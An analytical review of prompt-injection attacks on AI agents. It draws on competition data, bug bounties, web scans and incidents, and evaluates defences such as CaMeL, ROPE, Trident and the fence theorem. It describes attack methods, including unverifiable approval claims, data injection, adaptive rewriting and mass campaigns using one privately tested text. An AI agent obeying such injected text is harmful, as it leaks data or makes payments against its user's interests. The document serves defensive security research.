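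The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence. But if the same 50 people led in both attempts and successes, they succeeded more because they tried more often, and their success rate per attempt was no better than everyone else's.

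Some attacks worked in many scenarios and against many models, which is clearer evidence of skill. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker with a text like that can reuse it on a new task with very little extra work.

### How attacks transferred between models

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pair of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

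| Model the attack had beaten | Success against Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% (repeat) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% against Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% against weaker models |

Practising only on a weak model would therefore help an attacker little against Opus 4.5, but an attacker who has beaten Opus can expect to beat most other models too. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

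The scenarios could also explain part of this pattern. The 44 attacks in the Opus row come only from scenarios in which Opus failed, and in those scenarios any model may be easy to attack. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which would make transfer look more common than it is.

Newer models can resist old attacks better. The whole collection of attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison needs a correction because participants developed 344 of the attacks against the older model and none against the newer one. But even if all 344 worked again, the older model's rate on the remaining attacks would be about 37%, so most of the improvement is real.

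### Attackers who could not see the response

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that gave attackers a more limited view. Participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an email of its own, but they couldn't see its response, its standing instructions or the exact name of its email tool. The organisers did tell them how each defence worked. After every attempt, participants also learned which stages their email had passed, feedback that a stranger emailing someone's real assistant doesn't get.

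In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 attempts. The assistant's search found the attacker's email in about 362,000 of them, and detectors missed about 180,000 of those emails. Of the missed emails, 7,200 made the assistant use its email tool, and about 3,000, or 0.8% of all attempts, did so with the right address and content.

Detectors flagged another 21,400 emails that would otherwise have succeeded, almost nine in ten of the attacks that worked on the model. Emails that passed the detectors triggered the tool 4% of the time, compared with 19% for those that were caught, so the detectors also seem to have made the remaining attacks weaker. Text that looks harmless enough to pass a detector may be less effective at directing the model.

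A success rate below 1% per attempt did not mean that most teams failed. In one of the four types of task, the attacker had to get a profit forecast out of another email in the inbox. The first column below shows the share of teams that eventually managed this against GPT-4o-mini, and the second shows how many failed attempts successful teams made first, averaged over both models in the contest:

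| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 55 |
| TaskTracker, which monitors the model's internal activity | 44% | 165 |
| A language model as judge | 32% | 535 |
| All defences together | 17% | not reported |

The averages in the second column leave out teams that gave up, so they underestimate the effort an attacker should expect. The number of attempts also varied widely between teams. For the judge, the standard deviation was 960 attempts, so some teams needed very few and others needed thousands.

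In a second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked attacks that resembled earlier ones. Participants made another 90,916 attempts, and none beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences turned on. The organisers changed several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped most.

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest against later models, without the detectors. The attacks succeeded 23% of the time against GPT-5 and 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. The fixed-template attacks in older tests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 5% of the time against SecAlign. The contest attacks were written for two small models but transferred to much more capable ones, unlike the attacks on Qwen that failed against Opus 4.5.

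The difference between the 0.8% success rate in *LLMail-Inject* and Gray Swan's overall 3.2% doesn't show how much seeing the response helps an attacker. The models in *LLMail-Inject* were older and weaker, but they had detectors, which Gray Swan's organisers switched off. Without detectors, about 6.6% of the *LLMail-Inject* emails would have worked.

### A one-week bug bounty

Gray Swan has since run shorter contests with new scenarios. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports a one-week bug bounty with 11 scenarios. Expert testers competed for prizes without knowing which model they were attacking. Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each failed in 0.19% of attempts, Sonnet 4.6 in 1.41%, GPT-5.5 in 3.08% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 6.66%. The highest failure rate for any model was 14.29%.

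Each tester could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, but could fail any number of times. A criminal who finds a working attack would use it again, so the share of successful attempts in a real campaign could be much higher than these rates. Claude also ran without its usual protections, as in Gray Swan's benchmark, so the rates may understate its lead.

Here too, averages for a whole model hide differences between tasks. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same overall failure rate, but Sonnet 5 failed in 0.1% of coding attempts and 0.35% of attempts with other tools, while Opus 4.8 failed in 0.41% of coding attempts and in none with other tools.

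### Six thousand emails without a leak

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) described a public challenge to make an email assistant reveal a secret file. The assistant ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions named the file and prohibited sharing its contents. In three days, about 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails, and none got the secret. By June, around 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without success, according to Simon Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026).

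The emails were not independent. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began to skip emails that looked like further attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated exercise. Jain and colleagues found that a model that remembers earlier attempts is harder to attack. Zero successes in 6,000 emails therefore does not rule out a success rate above about 0.05% with 95% confidence, as it would if the emails were independent samples of the attacks this assistant will face.

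The number of people may be a better guide than the number of emails. Zero successes among 2,000 senders would rule out a success rate above about 0.15% per sender, but only for similar people making a similar effort. Each sent three emails on average, and Irarrázaval says most attacks were single attempts rather than long exchanges, whereas the most active participants in the Gray Swan competition made thousands of attempts each. If one person in 2,000 had the skill and patience to succeed, a random group of 2,000 would still have a 37% chance of including no such person.

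Other tests of the same model also give reason not to generalize from the email challenge. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 11 of 14 tasks with a graphical interface, and Jain and colleagues' attacker succeeded in half of the series in which it sought another user's password. The email challenge tested one secret, which the instructions specifically protected, but most users won't write a rule for every file and action an attacker might want.

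Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training against injections is working, but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. Both conclusions are reasonable. The challenge is good evidence that casual attackers with a few attempts rarely succeed against a strong model with clear instructions, but it is weak evidence about determined attackers and almost no evidence about other tasks.

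### Injections on the open web

Web scans also find injections that people planted outside competitions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to about 15,400.

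Website operators placed 81% of the injections in the archive on their own sites. Another 18% were in content such as job advertisements, and only 220 injections, or 2%, were in comments and other user posts. Many operators wanted to keep AI systems away from their content or to detect them, while others wanted to improve their reputation. A limit on how much of a page an attacker can write therefore wouldn't apply to these operators, who control the whole site.

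Attackers put little work into the wording, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues tested injections on 13 models that were summarising web pages. Smaller models followed the injections at most 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. These tests measured effects on summaries, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent would make a payment or delete a file.

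In April 2026, Google reported similar results from its own scan. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts at promotion, or requests that AI systems stay away or add context. The few that aimed to steal data or destroy files looked like experiments by individual website owners, and Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the importance of this increase is hard to judge without the underlying counts.

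Both scans used the same public archive, Common Crawl, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples would be. Both searched for known phrases. The security company Forcepoint did the same for *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* and found injections on live sites aimed at financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. Such searches find copied, unskilled attacks most easily. Many successful emails in *LLMail-Inject* read like ordinary office messages, and a search for known phrases would probably miss similar text on a web page.

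Site owners can copy a known injection template onto their pages with almost no effort, so a low success rate doesn't deter them. Google attributes the lack of skilled attacks to high effort and low reward. Injections used to be difficult, and a hijacked system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google expects more and better attacks as agents become more capable and attackers use AI to automate their work.

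### Confirmed flaws and known incidents

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an injection in an email to expose information. Microsoft listed it in 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, and Abdelnabi and colleagues cite it as evidence that injections already affect important products. The listing establishes that a commercial assistant was vulnerable, but it doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw to steal information, how many attackers knew of it, or what an attack cost to develop.

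Demonstrations by researchers have the same limitation. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude's browser extension and an agent's stored memory. These attacks show that specialists with time to study a product can find a way in, but not how many criminals can do the same.

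There is some evidence of attackers with a practical aim. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a threat research team, reported an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, the first such case it had seen. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. Ready-made tools would let people with little skill use attacks that took someone else weeks to develop.

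Large companies may inject instructions too. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The prompts were part of the company's anti-abuse measures. A cloud provider can write text into any response its service sends, so a budget of one or two poisoned items would greatly understate its power over agents that use the service.

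### One message to a thousand inboxes

An attacker's budget can be set per target, which limits what they may do to one user's agent, or per campaign, which limits what they may do across all targets. The difference matters because, as Anthropic notes, one injection on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to choose victims.

Suppose that one in every 100 texts an attacker writes works on a certain email agent, and that a working text succeeds half the time. The average success rate is then 0.5% per message. Suppose also that every agent reads its messages and nobody intervenes. Three attackers who each send 1,000 messages could get very different results:

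| Attacker's plan | Messages per target | Chance of any success | Expected number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different texts to one person | 1,000 | 99% | 1 |
| One untested text to 1,000 people | 1 | 1% | 5 |
| One text that worked in private tests, to 1,000 people | 1 | almost 100% | 500 |

A limit of one message per target would stop the first attacker almost completely and have no effect on the other two. The third attacker would need about 200 private tests on average to find a working text, but no victim would see these tests.

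The choice of budget also depends on who makes the claim. Any one recipient of the untested text faces a 0.5% risk, which they might accept. But the company that provides the agent faces a 1% chance that about 500 customers' agents will be hijacked at once. If attackers send 100 such texts, each written independently, the company has a 63% chance of at least one outbreak of that size. A test that reports only the average success rate per attempt can't distinguish such an outbreak from 500 unrelated incidents spread over a long period.

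### How detection limits repeated tries

Competitions place few limits on failure. Participants in *LLMail-Inject* paid no penalty for a failed attempt, whereas someone who attacks a real inbox may lose an account or alert the victim. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to the attacker being blocked with probability d. The chance of succeeding before being blocked is

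p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With the 0.19% success rate from the bug bounty and a 5% chance of being blocked after each failure, the attacker succeeds before being blocked less than 4% of the time. With the 6.66% rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the attacker succeeds 59% of the time. Detection therefore adds most to a model that is already robust, because the attacker needs many attempts. The calculation assumes that a blocked attacker can't return, but someone who can open new email accounts cheaply may be able to start again after each block.

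High volume attracts attention, but this doesn't always help the victim. During the email challenge, thousands of incoming messages and the assistant's rapid activity triggered Google's fraud detection. Google suspended the account of Irarrázaval, the recipient, and took three days to restore it. A per-sender limit could have stopped one participant who sent 20 versions of an attack in four minutes.

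A campaign with one message per target leaves no such pattern in any single inbox. An email provider can notice the same text arriving in thousands of inboxes, but the attacker can vary the wording. Victims may also report the attack. If an injection hijacks 500 agents and each user has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance that at least one user does so is above 99%. A report will help later targets, but not the first 500 if the attacker sent all the messages at once.

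Whether users notice an attack depends partly on the model. In the Gray Swan competition, about three-quarters of the harmful actions by Opus 4.5 failed the check on the final response, compared with about half for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that often reveals an attack after carrying it out may therefore shorten a campaign, but it does not protect the first victims.

Detection is less of an obstacle for attackers on the web. An agent that ignores an injection on a page may not mention it, so failed attempts may go unreported. Khodayari and colleagues also found that about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Unlike an email, a page containing an injection can stay online and give the attacker a new attempt with every agent that visits.

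### Who takes part and what goes unreported

Prizes influence where people spend their effort. *LLMail-Inject* awarded more points for harder tasks and for solving them early. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that teams often developed an attack on one task and reused it on others, so the success rate per attempt depends on the order in which teams tried the tasks as well as on each task's difficulty. The success rate per team partly corrects for this, but teams still chose which tasks to enter.

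Volunteers also differ from criminals in what they stand to gain. Gray Swan's prize pool came to about $86 per participant, and the organisers shared successful attacks with the developers of the affected models. Participants in *LLMail-Inject* knew the organisers would publish their submissions. Anyone with an attack that could steal from thousands of people would have a financial reason to keep it out of a competition. But competitions also attract people who enjoy the problem and will make thousands of attempts for little money, which a criminal with easier targets might not do.

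Competition results can overstate or understate how likely attacks are to succeed in the real world. Full visibility and free retries make success more likely than it would be for most outsiders. But the absence of some skilled attackers, and rules that stop participants from reusing a successful attack, make it less likely.

Public reports of attacks on deployed agents are also incomplete. Researchers publish the attacks that work, and news outlets cover the striking ones, so failed attacks are underrepresented. Successful thefts may be missing too, because a company can fix a flaw without announcing that anyone used it, and a user whose agent concealed a harmful action may blame the loss on something else. The small number of publicly confirmed thefts is therefore weak evidence that few have occurred.

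## Proofs about agent designs that limit what an injection can do

Some agent designs come with guarantees that don't depend on how capable the attacker is, which is useful because competitions and public reports can't show how capable undetected attackers are. The attacker may write any text, in any number of items, and try as often as they like. The design limits which tools the agent may call in response, how often, and with what values, so in effect the budget applies to the agent instead of the attacker. Unlike certificates that count edits or documents, these guarantees don't weaken as the attacker writes more.

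The simplest case is an agent without a payment tool, since nothing it reads can make it pay anyone. Keeping some of that certainty is harder for an agent that has to make payments.

### A plan written before the agent reads

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes the mechanism. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel's address in a colleague's email and send it to the user's partner. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

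1. A planning model reads the request, but no emails, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the email, extracts the address and sends it to the partner.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the email's text, a second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the address. This model has no tools and can't pass instructions to the planning model.
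4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

An injection in the email can't add a payment, because the program contains no payment. But it could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so CaMeL also needs the labels and policies. For example, a policy might block sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email. Security researchers call this technique information-flow control, and it is much older than language models. FIDES, another agent design, also uses it, labeling data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is.

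### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

*Trident* (2026), which presents a competing design, measured a much larger drop in task completion. Under attack, CaMeL completed 46% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1 and 51% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while undefended agents completed 57% and 87%. Again, no attack on CaMeL succeeded. But no attack on the undefended Sonnet 4.5 agent succeeded either, so with that model CaMeL lowered task completion by 36 percentage points with no measurable gain in security. It does protect the user against attacks that the test doesn't contain.

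Different models may explain part of the gap between the two results, since the planning model has to write correct code for data it has never seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the planner also needs a description of the format in which each tool returns its results. AgentDojo's default tool descriptions don't include the format, but someone can add it once for each set of tools.

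The perfect security score also depends on which attacks are included. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that corrupt the agent's data without changing its plan, so that the agent mistakes the attacker's text for a trusted field. These succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 23.1% against CaMeL, even though the researchers extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer to the user. CaMeL limits which actions can follow from untrusted text, but it can't ensure that the quarantined model extracts the right value.

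Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels in their own system. Information can leak through a program's indirect dependence on private data, or through errors that an attacker triggers. CaMeL does not aim to prevent misleading summaries, because they do harm without a tool call.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

A proof that an agent doesn't leak needs a definition of a leak. The strictest classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests would fail this test because even its ordinary replies depend on the user's private calendar.

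*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) offers a weaker definition of security and a framework, PlanTERS, for proving that an agent meets it. The definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same runtime monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. Two runs form a leak if the attacker sends the same text in both, the user's private data differs, and the attacker sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference agent has a leak between the same two sets of private data.

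A different text from the attacker can cause the reference agent's leak. The calendar assistant is therefore acceptable, because an injection that makes it send the calendar reveals only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed. If the injection also makes it send a password reset code, the assistant fails, because no email would make the reference agent send that code.

In Dongol's main example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, and an injection in the email makes the agent use it to send the account number to the attacker's website. The reference agent never contacts the website, so this is an added leak. If the monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent reads the email, the model may still try to use the tool, but the monitor blocks the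 call and the attacker sees nothing.

The fence theorem generalises this example. If, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure. This holds for any plan, any untrusted text and any number of poisoned items. The two main conditions are that each instruction the model obeys leads to a single tool call, and that neither private data nor the monitor's answers affect when the model obeys.

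The proof matches the real agent with a reference agent step by step. An injected call can occur only after the first untrusted read, when the monitor blocks it without any visible effect or change to its own state. This leaves the real agent in the same position as a reference agent that waited. At every other step, both agents do the same thing, so the attacker receives the same messages in the same order from either one. The proof assistant Isabelle checked this theorem and verdicts on 25 example agents, in about 31,600 lines.

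The protection depends on when the plan withdraws the tools. If it withdraws them after the agent reads the email but before the agent looks up the account number, an injection can still leak whatever was already in the agent's memory. The rule by Das and colleagues that stops an assistant from sending email once it has read its inbox is a similar restriction that also covers stored memory.

### Limits on calls and approvals

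A fence is expensive if the agent has to send a reply after reading. Dongol therefore also examines milder rules, including limits on the number of calls and approvals by the user:

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One message per run, planned for after the email | Leaks | The injected message can use up the limit first |
| One message per run, sent before the email | Secure against injected messages | Nothing remains for the injection to use |
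| User approves the next use of the mail tool | Leaks | The injected message can use the approval |
| User approves the exact message | Secure if the attacker can't see timing | Only the approved text can go out |
| Labels in the style of CaMeL | Secure if the attacker can't see refusals | The monitor refuses private data, including in the honest reply |
| The same labels, but the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | The choice of branch reveals private data |

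A one-message limit can therefore fail completely or work perfectly, depending on when the plan sends its one message. If the injected message goes first, the limit also blocks the user's own reply.

In the last row, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0. Neither number is private, so both pass the label check, but an injected answer can make the choice between them depend on the user's notes. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this channel, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

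Limiting the number of calls also does little to bound the damage unless the rule limits what each call can do. One email can carry every secret the agent has, and one payment can empty an account. Capping each payment isn't enough either, because several payments below the cap can add up to more than the user intended. Trident's policies can count calls and compare them with earlier ones. In Trident's example, an agent may make one payment of at most $5,000 to a supplier already on file. The worst outcome is then a wrong payment of $5,000 to a known supplier, however many injections the agent reads.

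### What the fence theorem leaves out

Dongol's framework covers leaks but not other kinds of hijacking, such as deleting files or booking the wrong hotel. This omission matters less for the fence, because the monitor refuses injected calls to the withdrawn tools whether they would leak data or destroy it. In the other cases, a verdict of "secure" gives no assurance against sabotage.

The framework also requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. Many agents choose each tool call after seeing the last result, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The theorem does not cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. Memory that carries untrusted text between sessions violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

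The verdicts contain no probabilities, so a defence that lets through one injection in a million gets the same verdict as no defence. The proofs assume that the attacker chooses how the model misbehaves, so a design that marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it counts as leaking, however well it works in practice.

A monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure, so usefulness needs a separate test. The basic definition can also allow a serious leak. Suppose an assistant tells anyone who asks whether their guess at a PIN is correct. If an injection made it send the whole PIN, the assistant would still count as secure, because for any two PINs, some guess could have told them apart without the injection. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules out this leak, and the fence theorem's guarantee meets it.

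### Checking where each value came from

ROPE checks the values in each tool call instead of relying on a fixed plan. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request, but nothing untrusted, and sets a rule for each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. The rule can require the value to come from the request, from a sender the user named, or from the user's protected records. Ordinary software records the origin of everything the agent reads. When the agent tries to send, pay or delete something, the software checks that each sensitive value appears in full in a source its rule allows.

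*ROPE* proves that no value found only in text an attacker could have written can reach a parameter with an origin rule, and that rewording an injection can't change the decision about a given value. The proofs assume that the platform reports origins correctly, that attackers can't write to the protected records, and that the list of sensitive parameters is complete. Under these assumptions, they hold for any agent model and any number of attempts by the attacker.

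This explains why ROPE stopped every task injection from *AgentLAB*. Without a defence, the injections succeeded in 71% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 70% with Qwen3-235B. Spreading an attack over many steps changes when the agent reads each part, but the attacker's account number still comes from a source that ROPE doesn't accept. The researchers used the published attacks without adapting them to ROPE, but rewording alone could not have got a forbidden value through.

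On the harder benchmark *AgentDyn*, ROPE with GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks without an attack, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent. The standard attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, down from 49.6%.

Across *AgentDojo* and *AgentDyn*, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE, and all of them fell outside its guarantee. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a recipient the user had chosen. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value be determined entirely by text that an attacker could write.

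### Adaptive attacks on these designs

Tests of these designs have mostly used fixed lists of attacks, so in June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on Progent. In this defence, a language model writes rules for tool calls and ordinary software enforces them. The model may loosen the rules after it reads tool results, and the attack tried to persuade it to do so.

Narisetty and colleagues used a small agent model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three of AgentDojo's four workplaces, and averaged the results over three runs. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack did slightly worse, at 2.6%. They suggest that disguising the harmful action to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to carry it out.

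This is weak evidence that Progent can resist adaptive attackers. The researchers wrote one attack by hand and did not optimise it. In the office workplace, no attack succeeded even without a defence. The researchers also work for a company that builds similar security tools. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

Stronger attacks succeeded more often against some defenses. *ROPE* reports a test on *AgentDyn* in which an automated attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds. The attacker succeeded more than 12% of the time against Progent with two of the three models tested. With Qwen3-235B, rewriting raised the success rate from 7.1% to 28.5% against DRIFT, which uses a language model to judge departures from the original plan. Rewriting made almost no difference against ROPE.

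Adaptive attacks seem to work best when a model that reads untrusted text can then change what the agent is allowed to do. In ROPE and CaMeL, the models that write the rules or the plan never read the attacker's text. However, ROPE's own developers ran the comparison of defenses against adaptive attacks, and they left out CaMeL because it completed no tasks on the benchmark.

### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

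*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no defence can stop every injection without also blocking legitimate actions. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if that is true, but if it is false, the email is an attack, even though it contains no hidden instruction that would reveal it as one.

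Their theorem considers two situations that look identical to the agent, even after it has checked everything it can. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has produced the same appearance. The agent must act with the same probability p in both, so

chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the genuine request = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. An agent that never acts blocks every genuine request of this kind, and one that always acts carries out every attack.

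The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which doesn't prove that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit and add that better verification can tell the two situations apart. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work more independently.

Their experiments show how easily false claims can mislead a model that has to judge them by itself. An email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was allowed only to do tasks such as summarising emails. In each of 150 scenarios, an attacking model that knew the assistant's instructions had three series of up to 15 tries to make the assistant send an email. The attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails.

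This result does not apply to CaMeL. The assistant had a mail tool throughout, and only the model's judgement kept it from sending an email. A CaMeL program for summarising emails would contain no step that sends one, and an injected claim could not add that step, however convincing it was. A fence that withdrew the mail tool before the assistant read the inbox would have the same effect.

The theorem applies to these designs by limiting their usefulness. They set p = 0 for certain actions, which stops the attack but also blocks the genuine request. In an example from *ROPE*, a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE refuses the payment because it can't distinguish the payee's account from an attacker's. Without any attack, 96 of ROPE's failed tasks included a refused call, and in 83 of those the legitimate value came only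 from text that an attacker could have written.

Verification can remove the conflict in some of these cases. If the electricity company's account is already in the user's protected records, the agent can take the number from there and ignore the one in the bill. Asking the user also helps if the user has information the agent lacks.

Where no check is possible, the theorem doesn't show which error is worse. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 indistinguishable bills, one of them forged. Paying them all loses one payment, while refusing them all leaves the user with 999 genuine bills to handle. Many people would accept the loss if each bill were for $20, but few would at $20,000. A cap on payments is a reasonable compromise, because it limits the loss without requiring the agent to recognise the forgery.

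### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A fixed plan limits an agent most when the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in *AgentDyn*, all of which require the plan to change while the agent is working. Li and colleagues found this with every model in their main comparison, with and without attacks. They had told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the result doesn't count tasks that CaMeL might have completed with the user's approval.

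Such tasks are rare in AgentDojo, which helps explain CaMeL's better results there. Li and colleagues count six among its 97 user tasks, while *Trident* uses a broader definition and counts 20.

Trident is designed to let untrusted text influence the plan by a limited amount. Its planning model never receives the text. It sends questions to a quarantined model, which must choose each answer from a fixed list, and software counts each answer against a budget measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three suppliers uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Together, these two questions allow six combinations of answers. A second budget covers signals such as a refused call, which could also carry information from the attacker to the planner.

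If the budgets are β and σ bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions, with the user's responses and all random choices held fixed. With both budgets at zero, only one sequence is possible, so the attacker has no influence. The bound doesn't depend on how much text the attacker writes. However, it applies to each task separately, so an attacker who reaches 1,000 tasks gets a new budget in each.

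In practice, this bound doesn't offer much protection because it allows too many bits. Typical runs on Trident's own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals. Even 24 bits allow about 17 million sequences, and one bit is enough to trigger a harmful action if the rules permit that action. The budgets in the main tests were so high that they never stopped anything. Trident's more useful guarantee is that every call must pass a policy that an administrator wrote in advance and that neither the agent nor the user can override.

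*Trident* compares several designs on 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to the content that carries the injection. The attack success rates below assume that the user approves every request:

| Design | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Attack success, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack, Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
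| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

The designs that stop nearly all attacks without the user's help complete less than a tenth of the tasks. The fixed plan only partly explains this. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its policies blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. The policies were written for AgentDojo, so policies written for these tasks might have blocked fewer legitimate calls.

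FIDES and Trident complete far more tasks when they can ask the user, but part of the protection then depends on the user's attention. No attack on this benchmark succeeded against either design if the user rejected every request that named the attacker's target. Trident asked about once per run, and only 6% to 9% of its requests showed a call that the attacker wanted. A user who sees mostly legitimate requests may start approving them without reading them.

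*Trident* estimates, based on the attacks in its test, that the success rate against Trident would be at most 0.6% if the user approved one in ten of the attacker's requests. When the user approved everything, the strongest of several adaptive attacks raised the success rate with GPT-4.1 from 4.1% to 10.0%, though each success still required a request that showed the attacker's call.

Trident does much worse when untrusted text determines which actions to take than when it only determines a detail, such as which supplier to pay. Under attack, it completed 22% to 41% of the 18 tasks of the first kind, depending on the model. In a sample of 48 failed runs, only one failed because the planner needed text that Trident had hidden from it. Most of the others failed because a model chose the wrong record, value or tool, answered incorrectly or stopped too early, so better models might complete more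 of these tasks with the same guarantees.

Better models would help less with a request such as "do what this email says", which leaves the whole plan to the email, because an injected instruction looks just like the ones the user asked the agent to follow. On three tasks of this kind, attacks on Trident succeeded in 14% to 28% of runs when the user approved every request. The administrator's policy still limited what those attacks could do, but only the user could tell which of the instructions it allowed were genuine.
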